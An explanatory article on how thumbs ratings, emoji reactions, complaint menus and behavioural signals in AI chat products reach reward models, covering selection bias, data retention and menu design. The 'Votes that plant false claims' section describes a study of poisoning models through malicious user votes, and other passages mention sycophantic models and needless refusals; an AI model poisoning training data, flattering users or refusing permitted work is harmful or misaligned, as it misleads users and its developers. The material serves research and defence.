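# How the Design of User Feedback Buttons Shapes What AI Models Learn

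## Feedback buttons and the path from a click to the model

User feedback buttons are controls in an AI product for rating its answers. The most familiar are the thumbs up and thumbs down icons beneath answers in chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies use the ratings to find faults and to compare versions of a model before release, and some also train later models on them. In that case, the design of the buttons affects what the later models learn, because training can draw only on the complaints that people were able to make.

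### What products collect

Thumbs are one of several ways to gather judgements. Some require the user to give an opinion, and others read one into ordinary behaviour.

| Kind of feedback | What reaches the company | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | A press of thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer | The reason, and what a better answer would have looked like |
| Emoji reaction | A heart or similar symbol on one answer | The reason, and often any way to disapprove |
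| Complaint menu | A reason that the user picks from a list after a thumbs down | Any fault missing from the list |
| Report form | A claim that content is illegal, unsafe or against the rules | Ordinary faults of quality |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user prefers | Whether either answer was any good |
| Session survey | One score for a whole session | Which answer earned the score |
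| Behavioural signal | Something the user does anyway, such as keeping or deleting an edit | The user's opinion, which the company has to infer |

A thumbs rating is only up or down, but it can be stored with a much larger record. In AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's models, Google stores the prompts, the responses, any uploaded files and the model's settings along with the rating, according to its *Feedback* policy. Somebody still has to decide what the rating means. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) interpret a thumbs down on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger as a sign that the response was poor, inaccurate or unhelpful, which are different faults that need different fixes.

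Emoji reactions are narrower still. Users of Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, can hold a finger on an answer and pick a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found hearts on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. For training, the team labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it had none, so a good answer that nobody reacted to got the same label as a wrong one.

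ChatGPT users can also report a conversation through the complaint menu. OpenAI tells them to tap thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". A separate web form takes reports about conversations, shared links, forum posts and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. Both routes are for content that may break the law or OpenAI's terms, not for answers that are merely mistaken.

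A side-by-side choice gives a cleaner comparison because both answers respond to the same prompt. But when both answers are wrong, whichever one the user picks is still recorded as the better one. In a complaint titled *Stupid Feature* on OpenAI's user forum, one user said they had often been told to pick the better of two wrong answers.

Session surveys don't link a rating to a particular answer. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic records only the score, not the conversation. It may then ask for permission to upload the transcript, but it states on its *Data usage* page that it doesn't train models on the score or the transcript.

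Behavioural signals need no button. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, tracks whether edits by its model Composer stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Such signals cover people who would never press a button, but interpreting them takes some guesswork. Nie and colleagues, for instance, took a reply within ten minutes as a sign of an engaging and satisfactory answer, but a user may also reply that quickly to point out an error.

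### How a score changes a model

Engineers build a chat model in two broad stages. They first train it on a very large amount of text, which produces a base model that can continue a passage but doesn't reliably answer questions helpfully. The second stage is post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. Engineers give the model a prompt, let it write several answers and score them. They then adjust the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and repeat this over many prompts. This step needs only scores, so nobody has to write an ideal answer.

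That score is the reward, the number that training tries to increase. People could not score every answer a model writes during training, so engineers often train a second model to do it. This reward model takes in a conversation and an answer and predicts how people would judge the answer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Han and colleagues built one from Meta's hearts, training it on a million labelled examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. It could then score answers that no user had seen, which is how one heart per thousand messages can affect everything else the model being trained writes.

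Developers seldom rely on a single reward. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its Model Spec (its published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. In one of Meta's training runs, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and the predicted heart 0.1. Another run raised the weight of the predicted heart to 0.3 and kept the other two the same. Users' clicks can therefore change the model very little or a good deal, depending on a weight that users don't see.

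### What companies do with a click

A company may use a thumbs down to find a bug or to help decide whether to launch a new model, without ever turning it into a reward for training.

User reports helped Anthropic find problems in Claude Code in the spring of 2026, when some users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep its text short. Internal tests at first failed to reproduce the problems. Anthropic credits the people who used the /feedback command or posted specific examples online with making the repair possible. It fixed the bug and reversed the other two changes.

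OpenAI does this kind of work on a larger scale. Stuart Sy of OpenAI described the process in a 2026 talk, according to an account published by Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools. OpenAI pools ratings, bug reports and other complaints, sorts them into a hierarchy of known faults and searches for clusters that fit no existing category. It also uses a language model to read the conversations of users who allow training and extract corrections they typed into the chat. According to Sy, this increased the volume of usable feedback two to three times. If that is right, conversations contain at least as much usable feedback as all the other channels combined.

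Clicks also help companies decide whether to launch a model. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests of their character models and measured how widely and how deeply people engaged. Seven of eight new versions beat the baseline on both measures. Han and colleagues found a way to predict the result before users try a new version. They used their heart model to score ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts in live tests. They suggest using the score, together with other checks, to block a version that would do worse.

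Engineers can use an A/B test to choose among models without changing any of them. If they prepare several candidates and release the one with the most favourable clicks, those clicks have shaped what the public gets, even if the training data contains none of them.

Companies differ most in how directly they train on clicks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025 after the company withdrew an update that flattered users, describes thumbs ratings as one way to teach models to apply the principles in the Model Spec. Nie and colleagues were more cautious. They based their main reward on the choices of trained annotators, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They built models to predict several of those signals but ended up using two, the chance of a thumbs up and the chance that the user continues, and only to select answers as examples for fine-tuning.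 At the other extreme, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor turn users' responses to the current Composer into rewards, update the model, test it and release the result, as often as every five hours.

### What a rating sends, and how long companies keep it

People can usually stop a company from training on their chats by changing a setting, but giving feedback makes an exception to that setting. This is true of all three companies below as of late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

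| Company and product | What goes along with the feedback | Use in training after an opt-out | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | The entire conversation | Possible | No separate period for rated chats |
| Anthropic, Claude | The entire conversation, without raw material from connected services | Possible | Up to five years |
| Google, Gemini | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps | Possible | Up to three years |

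These periods are long compared with those for unrated chats. When a Claude user deletes an ordinary conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, but it keeps feedback for five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Google keeps a Gemini chat for 72 hours if the user has switched off "Keep activity", but for up to three years if the same user sends feedback and a reviewer reads it. OpenAI also deletes chats within 30 days of the user's request, unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* contains no special rule for rated chats, so it is unclear how long one may stay in a training set. Anthropic detaches the material from the user's identity before using it, and Google does so when it stores what reviewers have read.

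In August 2025, Anthropic published a policy that reversed the default for training on ordinary Claude chats. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that users previously had to opt in to training and must now opt out. The opt-out does not cover feedback. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause that makes this exception, which applies to anything users have "explicitly reported" to Anthropic.

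OpenAI and Anthropic write that they "may" train on a rated conversation. Anthropic's September 2026 privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Feedback storage of full conversation*, uses "may" even for storing the conversation. Users cannot tell whether a particular click ever reached a model.

Business accounts have the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on their content unless the customer opts in, which a developer can do by giving feedback in the Playground, its testing site, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic does not train on business chats either, except those that users rate, according to the business edition of its *Is my data used for model training?*. Owners of a team or enterprise plan can turn off the rating buttons for everyone.

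Because of these exceptions, people who have opted out and office workers who use Claude under the default business terms contribute almost no training data except the conversations they rated. A company therefore has hardly any unrated chats from these groups to compare with the rated ones.

### What has to happen before a click corrects a fault

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a search through past ChatGPT conversations for moments when a user's mood worsened. OpenAI's reasoning models read the conversations and judged what the assistant had done wrong. In one, a user wanted an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without checking first or making a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. Feedback buttons can correct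 a fault like this only if four conditions hold.

1. The user notices the fault. Here the missing data made it obvious, but Sheahan also reports failures that seemed imperceptible to the people in the conversation.
2. The user clicks. This user complained in the chat, and a typed complaint adds nothing to the thumbs data unless the person also presses a thumb. When Sy asked the audience at the 2026 talk who had used ChatGPT, rated a response, filed a bug report and contacted support, fewer hands went up at each step.
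3. The user can express what went wrong. A bare thumbs down on the macro looks the same as a thumbs down on a dull joke. The complaint menu would need an entry for an assistant that should have asked first, or the user would have to write a comment.
4. The click survives its conversion into a reward, with enough weight to matter. Engineers may filter it out, the reward model may draw the wrong lesson from it (that users dislike macros, say), or the other rewards may outweigh it.

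The losses at each step multiply. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people run a macro with this fault, 6,000 of them notice it, and 1% of those who notice press thumbs down. If half of those 60 users pick a reason that describes the fault, 30 usable complaints remain. The other 4,000 people believe the macro worked, and if 1% of them press thumbs up, the faulty code gets 40 approvals.

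## Who clicks, and on which answers

In the macro example, the faulty code collected more approvals than usable complaints. The ratings of a whole product can be distorted in the same way, because the answers that users rate differ from the ones they don't. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it can mislead a company even if every click is honest.

### How click rates change the approval share

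Suppose that a share p of users are satisfied with their answers. Satisfied users press thumbs up at a click rate of u, and dissatisfied users press thumbs down at a click rate of d. The approval share, meaning thumbs up as a share of all thumbs ratings, is then:

approval share = pu / (pu + (1 − p)d)

In an invented example, 90% of 100,000 users are satisfied, and 0.5% of those press thumbs up, which makes 450 approvals. Of the 10,000 dissatisfied users, 3% press thumbs down, which makes 300 complaints. Thumbs up make up 60% of the clicks, even though 90% of users were satisfied.

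Now suppose the company adds a second screen that asks for a reason after each thumbs down. Some people find this tedious and stop complaining, so d drops to 1% and only 100 complaints arrive. The approval share rises to 82%, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

ChatGPT has shown some users a second screen after they pressed a feedback button. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reproduces screenshots from May 2023, when either thumb opened a comment window, and from May 2024, when a thumbs down led to a list of categories. The number of ratings lost because of such a screen depends partly on when the company stores them. If it stores a thumbs down at the first press, the rating still counts when the user closes the next screen. But people who remember the screen may not bother to press the button next time.

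The formula is easier to reason with as a ratio:

thumbs up ÷ thumbs down = (satisfied users ÷ dissatisfied users) × (u ÷ d)

Before the second screen, the company gets 9 × 1/6, or 1.5, approvals for every complaint, an approval share of 60%. It can't work out satisfaction from these counts without knowing u ÷ d, and it can't tell whether silent users are pleased. With the second screen, a model that satisfied 75% of users would also get an approval share of 60%. If the company introduced the screen and this worse model on the same day, its approval share would not change.

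A/B tests avoid part of this problem. Both groups see the same buttons, so if satisfied and dissatisfied users each click at the same rates for both models, a difference in approval share reflects a difference in satisfaction. Without the second screen, a new version that satisfied 80% of users would get an approval share of 40%, compared with 60% for the old one. But a model can also change the click rates. If a warmer tone made satisfied users 50% more likely to press thumbs up, the approval share would rise from 60% to 69% even though no more users were satisfied. And p measures satisfaction, not whether the answer was right, so a model whose mistakes are harder to spot will get better ratings.

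### Which failures reach the data

As with the macro, each kind of failure reaches the data in proportion to how often it occurs, how often users notice it and how often those users click. The figures below are invented and cover a million answers.

| Failure | Answers that contain it | Users who notice | Click rate among those who notice | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 10,000 | 100% | 3% | 300 |
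| Factual error | 30,000 | 20% | 2% | 120 |
| Flattering but bad advice | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 2 |

Refusals make up a fifth of these failures but 71% of the complaints. Bad advice is just as common but accounts for less than 1% of complaints. Engineers who rank problems by complaint count would start with refusals and might never get to the bad advice. A reward model trained on the same ratings would learn from 150 complaints about refusals for every one about bad advice.

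If 0.5% of the users who notice nothing wrong press thumbs up, the factual errors get 120 approvals and 120 complaints, so the ratings contain no net evidence against them. The bad advice gets about 50 approvals and two complaints, so training on these ratings would encourage it.

A better button can raise the click rate among people who have noticed a failure, but it can't help other users notice one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) describe this as a basic difficulty for any method based on feedback. A user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or content with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

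### Correcting for missing ratings

Researchers have studied a similar problem for years in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. People tend to rate the things that interest them, so ratings are "missing not at random", as *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) puts it.

In statistics, data are missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the analyst can see. For example, if people rate less often on phones than on laptops, and nothing else affects whether they rate, an analyst can calculate satisfaction separately for each device and then weight the results by each device's share of use. Data are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves. This is true of thumbs ratings whenever satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates, because a person's opinion affects whether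 they give it.

One remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied to recommender systems. The propensity of a rating is the probability that the user would give it. The analyst divides each rating by its propensity, so that a rating from a group that seldom clicks counts for more:

estimated average = (1 ÷ number of answers) × sum of (rating ÷ propensity) over the rated answers

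In the first example, satisfied users click thumbs up with a propensity of 0.5%, so each thumbs up stands for 200 satisfied users. Dissatisfied users click thumbs down with a propensity of 3%, so each thumbs down stands for about 33 dissatisfied users. The 450 thumbs up then represent 90,000 users and the 300 thumbs down represent 10,000, which gives the true satisfaction rate of 90%.

This works only if the analyst knows the propensities. An engineer can estimate how click rates vary with device, language or length of conversation, but can't tell from the ratings alone how many dissatisfied users stayed silent. If the company kept using 3% after the second screen had cut the real rate to 1%, it would estimate from its 100 complaints that about 3,300 people were dissatisfied, instead of 10,000, and conclude that 96% of users were satisfied.

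Some recommender methods estimate propensities from a large set of biased ratings, then correct them using a small set of unbiased ratings. The unbiased set is small because those ratings are expensive to collect. For a chat assistant, they could come from a survey of randomly chosen users.

Weighting can't recover a failure that nobody reports, because it multiplies the number of complaints, and that number is zero. A failure that people report very rarely is nearly as hard to measure. If one affected user in 100,000 complains, each complaint gets a weight of 100,000, so a single click raises the estimate from zero to 100,000 cases. An analyst can cap the weights to prevent such jumps, but then the estimate for that failure will be too low.

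Failures that users like are a separate problem. In the table above, the flattering advice got about 50 thumbs up. With the correct weight of 200 each, they represent roughly 10,000 satisfied users. That estimate is accurate, since nearly everyone who received the advice was satisfied, but the advice was still bad. A survey of randomly chosen users would produce the same result, because it would also rely on what users thought of the advice.

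### How many answers users rate, and who rates them

In the few products with published figures, users rate between about 0.1% and 4% of messages. Meta AI is at the low end, with hearts on about 0.1% of messages. Nam and colleagues studied an assistant in a code editor used by Google's own programmers, examining nine weeks of logs from spring 2025 for a sample of 372 people who had each made more than ten requests. They sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. The ratings came from 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues think people have too little reason to interrupt their work to rate a reply.

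The highest rate comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. It was far weaker than current assistants, but Meta published unusually full data about its users' clicks. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users gave a thumbs rating at least once and that 19% of conversations contained one. Users rated roughly 4% of the bot's messages. Many of them probably came to try out a new chatbot, and may have been more willing to rate it than someone at work would be.

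Data from BlenderBot also allow an estimate of u ÷ d. Users clicked thumbs up and thumbs down about equally often, so the approval share was near 50%. But crowdworkers whom Xu and colleagues paid to judge a sample of the bot's messages called 83% of them good. If users were satisfied about as often as the crowdworkers, there were nearly five satisfied reactions for every dissatisfied one, and dissatisfied users must have been about five times as likely to click. This estimate is rough because the crowdworkers often disagreed with users about particular messages.

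People may lean even further towards criticism when they type. Nam and colleagues used a language model to search the programmers' messages for sentiment. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of them, and the negative messages outnumbered the positive by about seven to one. Programmers often had to explain what was wrong to get a better answer, but they gained nothing by thanking the assistant. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise found little praise in two public collections of chats. The prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Perhaps some people were pleased that a model had gone along with an offensive request, but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

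There is less evidence about who rates answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. More than half of those said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are higher than the rates in the logs partly because one click in a long session counts as a "yes" in the survey, but as only a small fraction of the messages in the logs. The researchers also advertised on forums for active users and screened paid participants with a question about giving feedback, so their sample can't show how common rating is.

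Within the sample, daily users were more likely than others to have pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and people who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both links were weak. Of 78 people who had never given feedback, 27 didn't know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback would change nothing.

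Cooper and Zafiroglu also found a moderate link between a person's region and whether they had written a comment. They found no such link for thumbs ratings, but the sample included only nine people from Asia and 23 from North America, too few to compare countries. If feedback habits do differ by region, a reward model could learn those differences as differences in answer quality. Suppose 90% of the speakers of each of two languages are satisfied, and 0.5% of satisfied speakers press thumbs up. Among dissatisfied speakers, 3% press thumbs down in the first language and 6% in the second. Thumbs up would then make up 60% of ratings in the first language and 43% in the second, and a reward model could learn that answers in the second language are worse.

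The mix of users also changes over time. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that early users were disproportionately male, that this gap later narrowed dramatically, and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. A survey from 2023 may therefore describe today's raters poorly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, notes that different models attract different groups of people. Findings about ChatGPT's users may therefore not hold for other assistants.

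Some researchers keep ratings out of most of their analysis because the people who rate, and the tasks they rate, may not be representative. For *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024, each with about 100,000 conversations. One was a random sample of all conversations, and the other included only conversations with a thumbs rating. They used the rated set only to measure approval, citing its "potential for strong selection bias".

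They then had a language model judge whether Copilot had completed the user's task, and compared the results with the thumbs. Across types of work, completion rate and approval share had a correlation above 0.75. Both were higher for writing and explaining than for making images or analysing data. So ratings can help rank broad types of task, even if the approval share is inaccurate. The agreement is weaker evidence about hidden errors, since a language model that reads only the conversation may miss the same mistakes as the user.

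A finding about ChatGPT calls for the same caution. In a passage quoted by National Review, Chatterji and colleagues report that "Asking" messages, in which people want information or advice, scored higher on quality than "Doing" messages, in which they want a finished piece of work, both in direct user feedback and on a classifier that estimated satisfaction. ChatGPT may be better at answering questions, but errors may also be harder to notice in explanations. People see at once that a program has crashed, but they may never learn that an explanation was wrong. They would then be more satisfied with explanations even if both kinds of answer were wrong equally often.

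### Stars and thumbs at Netflix

In 2016, Netflix tested replacing its five-star scale for films and shows with thumbs, using hundreds of thousands of users. The thumbs drew three times as many ratings as the stars (Samuelson, 2017, *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*). Netflix made the switch the next year.

Choosing a thumb takes less thought than choosing among five stars, but Netflix also believed that people understood the two symbols differently. CBS News' *Netflix Ditches Star Rating System For 'Thumbs Up, Thumbs Down'* (2017) reports the company's explanation that shopping and review sites had taught people that stars feed into a public average, whereas they knew that thumbs "teach the system about their tastes". Netflix's stars had always shown how much the company expected that particular viewer to enjoy something, not an average. Many users had therefore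 misunderstood what their own ratings were for, and changing the symbol may have partly fixed that.

Netflix had another reason to drop its star ratings. Its head of product, Todd Yellin, saw a large gap between what people rated highly and what they watched, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017). His example was a documentary about political unrest that a viewer might give five stars. Variety reported that Netflix at one point held over 10 billion ratings and that more than half of its members had rated over 50 titles. The company still came to find ratings less relevant than other signals.

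These results only partly apply to chat assistants. Netflix viewers who rate a film can expect better suggestions in return, but ChatGPT users can't count on any visible benefit from rating an answer, so a simpler button might raise the click rate by much less. A company could also interpret the gap Yellin described between ratings and viewing in two ways. It could conclude that viewing is the more accurate measure of what people like, or that star ratings show what people valued on reflection while viewing shows what they chose when they were tired. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides whether to rely on users' considered ratings or on whether they kept chatting.

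More ratings don't necessarily mean better ones, either. If a simpler button made satisfied users four times as likely to click and dissatisfied users one and a half times as likely, the company in the invented example would go from 450 approvals and 300 complaints to 1,800 approvals and 450 complaints. The total would triple, and the approval share would rise from 60% to 80% with the same model. Netflix's 200% figure measures only volume, so it doesn't show whether the balance between approval and disapproval also shifted.

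### Hostile raters

Some people click dishonestly, and others try to make a model misbehave and reward it when it does. Meta had to deal with both when it trained BlenderBot 3x on conversations with the public. Xu and colleagues studied 227,637 conversations and classed about a quarter as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of their messages. Some people in these conversations were testing the bot's limits, and others sent abuse.

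People in adversarial conversations rated messages less often than other visitors. They gave a thumbs up to 1.5% of the bot's messages and a thumbs down to 1.6%, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% in ordinary conversations. Much of this feedback still seemed sincere. Crowdworkers agreed that 81% of the messages with a thumbs up in adversarial conversations were good, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations. Part of that gap exists because the bot did worse in adversarial conversations overall. Among messages nobody rated, crowdworkers called 77% good in adversarial conversations and 85% in ordinary ones.

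To remove bad raters, Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings and discarded the ratings of users who disagreed with its predictions too often, assuming they were careless or hostile. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on the user ratings only from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many examples, but it had an advantage because crowdworkers had also supplied the test's correct answers. Combining the crowdworkers' labels with the filtered user ratings gave 89.2%.

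Xu and colleagues then compared ways of using the ratings to train a small version of the chatbot. In one run they trained directly on the ratings, making messages with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely. In another they first trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to label all the bot's messages, including the great majority that no user had rated. They used a reward model to estimate what share of the new chatbot's answers were good, and a separate score to measure how closely the wording matched answers written by members of the laboratory.

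| What the small chatbot learned from | Answers judged good by a reward model | Match with expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| Its original training only | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All the bot's past messages, without ratings | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Raw user ratings | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| User ratings extended by a reward model trained on them | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Labels from a reward model that also learned from crowdworkers and safety data | 90.4% | 17.48 |

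Compared with using no ratings, training on the raw ratings improved one measure slightly and made the other worse. Extending the same ratings to every message improved both, probably because it gave the chatbot far more examples and averaged out some of the noise. The first measure favors models that learned from a reward model, because a reward model also produces the scores. The second measure, which also improved, doesn't have this bias.

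Xu and colleagues then trained the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, and human evaluators judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The gain can't all be credited to users' clicks, because the training also used crowdworkers' labels.

Using a reward model to fill in missing ratings doesn't remove the selection effect, because the model generalises from the ratings it has. If users never complained about a certain kind of error because they never noticed it, the ratings give the model no basis for scoring it lower, and it may label thousands of unrated answers that contain the error as good.

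### Votes that plant false claims

BlenderBot's adversarial visitors had no common aim, but a user with one might use votes to teach a model something false, which researchers call poisoning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this using only prompts and votes, without being able to edit the training data or the model's answers. They mixed malicious votes with ordinary feedback and trained small open models on the mix.

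After training, the models picked a planted falsehood much more often in multiple-choice questions, whether it concerned an invented animal or fake financial news. Their scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that checked only such tests would not have noticed. The effect was much weaker on open questions, where the models mostly answered from what they had learned before. Even very heavy poisoning produced the false claim in only a minority of those answers.

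Insecure programming habits were an exception and often appeared in code that the models wrote freely. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than overriding what it knows.

In these experiments, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes and much less on the number of honest ones. Most honest votes are about other subjects, so they don't contradict the false claim. A few hundred malicious votes among a million would hardly change a product's approval share, but they could easily be the only votes on an obscure topic.

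The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Commercial products may also have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Hillel and colleagues told major AI companies about the problem and called for better ways to clean and audit feedback, but they didn't test any such methods.

Companies have some defences. They can discard unreliable raters, as Xu and colleagues did. That filter was meant for noisy and mischievous users, though, and nobody has shown that it would stop a planned attack. Companies can also mix clicks with labels from people they trust. Finally, they can limit how much clicks count, as Meta did with hearts and the thumbs on its AI characters.

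All of these defences discard some clicks or give them less weight, which is a problem when honest complaints are already scarce. The first user to spot a real fault will disagree with the model's predictions, just as a hostile user does, so a filter that removes people for disagreeing may throw out the few reports of a failure that almost everyone else missed.

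## What the complaint menu lets users report

Even when a thumbs down passes every filter, engineers don't know why the user gave it. A complaint menu lets users give a reason, but its designers have to decide in advance which faults to list. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied the feedback forms of 32 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Google Search and six features of the shopping site eBay, which took part in the research. Every form that offered ready-made reasons included some about performance, but only some of these forms had reasons about harm or bias.

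### Menus and report forms in five products

Companies' help pages tell users how to open a complaint menu but rarely list all its options. The table gives the labels that companies or users have described publicly.

| Product | Known reasons for a bad rating | Other ways to report |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | "Safety or Legal concern"; at one time, an option for a "lazy" model | Web form for illegal content and policy violations |
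| Claude (Anthropic) | "Overactive refusal"; a text box | Email for safety problems; report button on shared chats; web form for illegal content and policy violations |
| Gemini (Google) | "Offensive / Unsafe"; a text box | "Report legal issue" |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | No published labels; in Microsoft 365, a pane for saying what went wrong | In the consumer version, a flag icon or "Report" |
| Replika (companion app) | "Downvote", "Offensive", "Meaningless" | "Report a problem", with a short comment |

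The evidence for these labels is uneven. OpenAI names only the safety option, in a guide to reporting content that breaks its rules. The "lazy" option comes from a user's post in *ChatGPT-4 defaults to lazy*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, and OpenAI may have removed the option since. For Claude, *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a March 2026 walkthrough by the software company Guideflow, describes a dropdown list of issue types but doesn't name them. *David Althaus's Shortform* provides one label, "overactive refusal", which Althaus chose after Claude would not transcribe a text about the man who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995.

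Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* gives "Offensive / Unsafe" as an example of a reason. Users with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can't add further feedback to their rating, so Google learns less about why they were unhappy. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *How can Copilot help you?* mentions the flag icon in the consumer version of Copilot.

None of these labels mentions manipulation, flattery or encouraging dependence, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft may have other options that they haven't described. Only Replika has published what looks like a complete list of reactions: upvote, downvote, love, offensive, funny and meaningless. Someone whose Replika had pressured them could press downvote, which the company suggests for messages where "something felt off", or type a comment. The company's example comments include "hostile message"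 and "Replika ignores me".

Replika also occasionally asks users whether a conversation makes them feel "Better", "The same" or "Worse". Users would probably rate flattery well on this question, but they might give a low rating to a companion that urged them to call a friend instead of chatting all evening.

Users can struggle to report even ordinary errors. Copilot gave the wrong dates for Ireland's bank holidays even though its sources were correct. O'hEidhin (2025) asked how to report the error in a post on Microsoft's forum titled *hallucination reporting in Microsoft Copilot search results*. An automated responder found no specific instructions for reporting hallucinations (content a model has made up) and pointed to the general feedback option.

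ChatGPT's form was more open at first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) offered up to twenty prizes of $500 in credits for reports of problematic answers during the product's first month. Novelty counted for a third of the score, so the contest rewarded people for describing risks OpenAI hadn't thought of. The comment window that followed had checkboxes based on whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless, and by 2024 a list of categories had replaced it. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe these changes as a shift from a wide opening to a narrow one. A list is quicker to fill in and its responses are much easier to count, but users can't pick a fault that its designers didn't foresee.

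### What users complain about in their own words

One way to judge a menu is to compare it with the complaints people make when nobody gives them a list. The best-known study of complaints about ChatGPT, *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), only partly allows this comparison. The researchers, led from the South Korean university KAIST, asked people to look through their chats from the past month and submit answers that had dissatisfied them. They collected 511 answers from 107 people. After removing unreliable entries and conversations with other versions of the model, they had 377 GPT-3.5 answers from 94 people. GPT-3.5 is now long out of date.

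Participants could choose several reasons for each answer and rated the severity of each from 1 to 10.

| Reason | Times chosen | Share of all choices | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 168 | 32% | 5.6 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 107 | 21% | 5.1 |
| Disappointing format or attitude | 106 | 20% | 6.1 |
| False or inconsistent information | 83 | 16% | 6.5 |
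| Unclear reasoning | 27 | 5% | 4.8 |
| Refusal to answer | 27 | 5% | 6.4 |
| Unlawful, unethical, harmful or biased content | 4 | 1% | 6.3 |

The list of reasons helped to produce the ethics figure, which is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Kim and colleagues drew up the seven reasons from 59 earlier papers and showed them to participants as examples before they began searching for bad answers. Participants were therefore looking for faults that the researchers had already described. They could also write in their own reasons, and the researchers later moved 14 of these entries into the existing categories.

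Two of Kim and colleagues' decisions about the categories matter for manipulation. They placed sycophancy under both inaccurate information and disappointing attitude, so nobody can tell from the totals how many people complained about it. They also left out papers about the potential risks of using language models, including students' overreliance, because they were studying faults in the answers that dissatisfied users. That was reasonable for a study of dissatisfaction, but a company that built its menu the same way would leave out dependence, because people who depend on an assistant may be satisfied with it.

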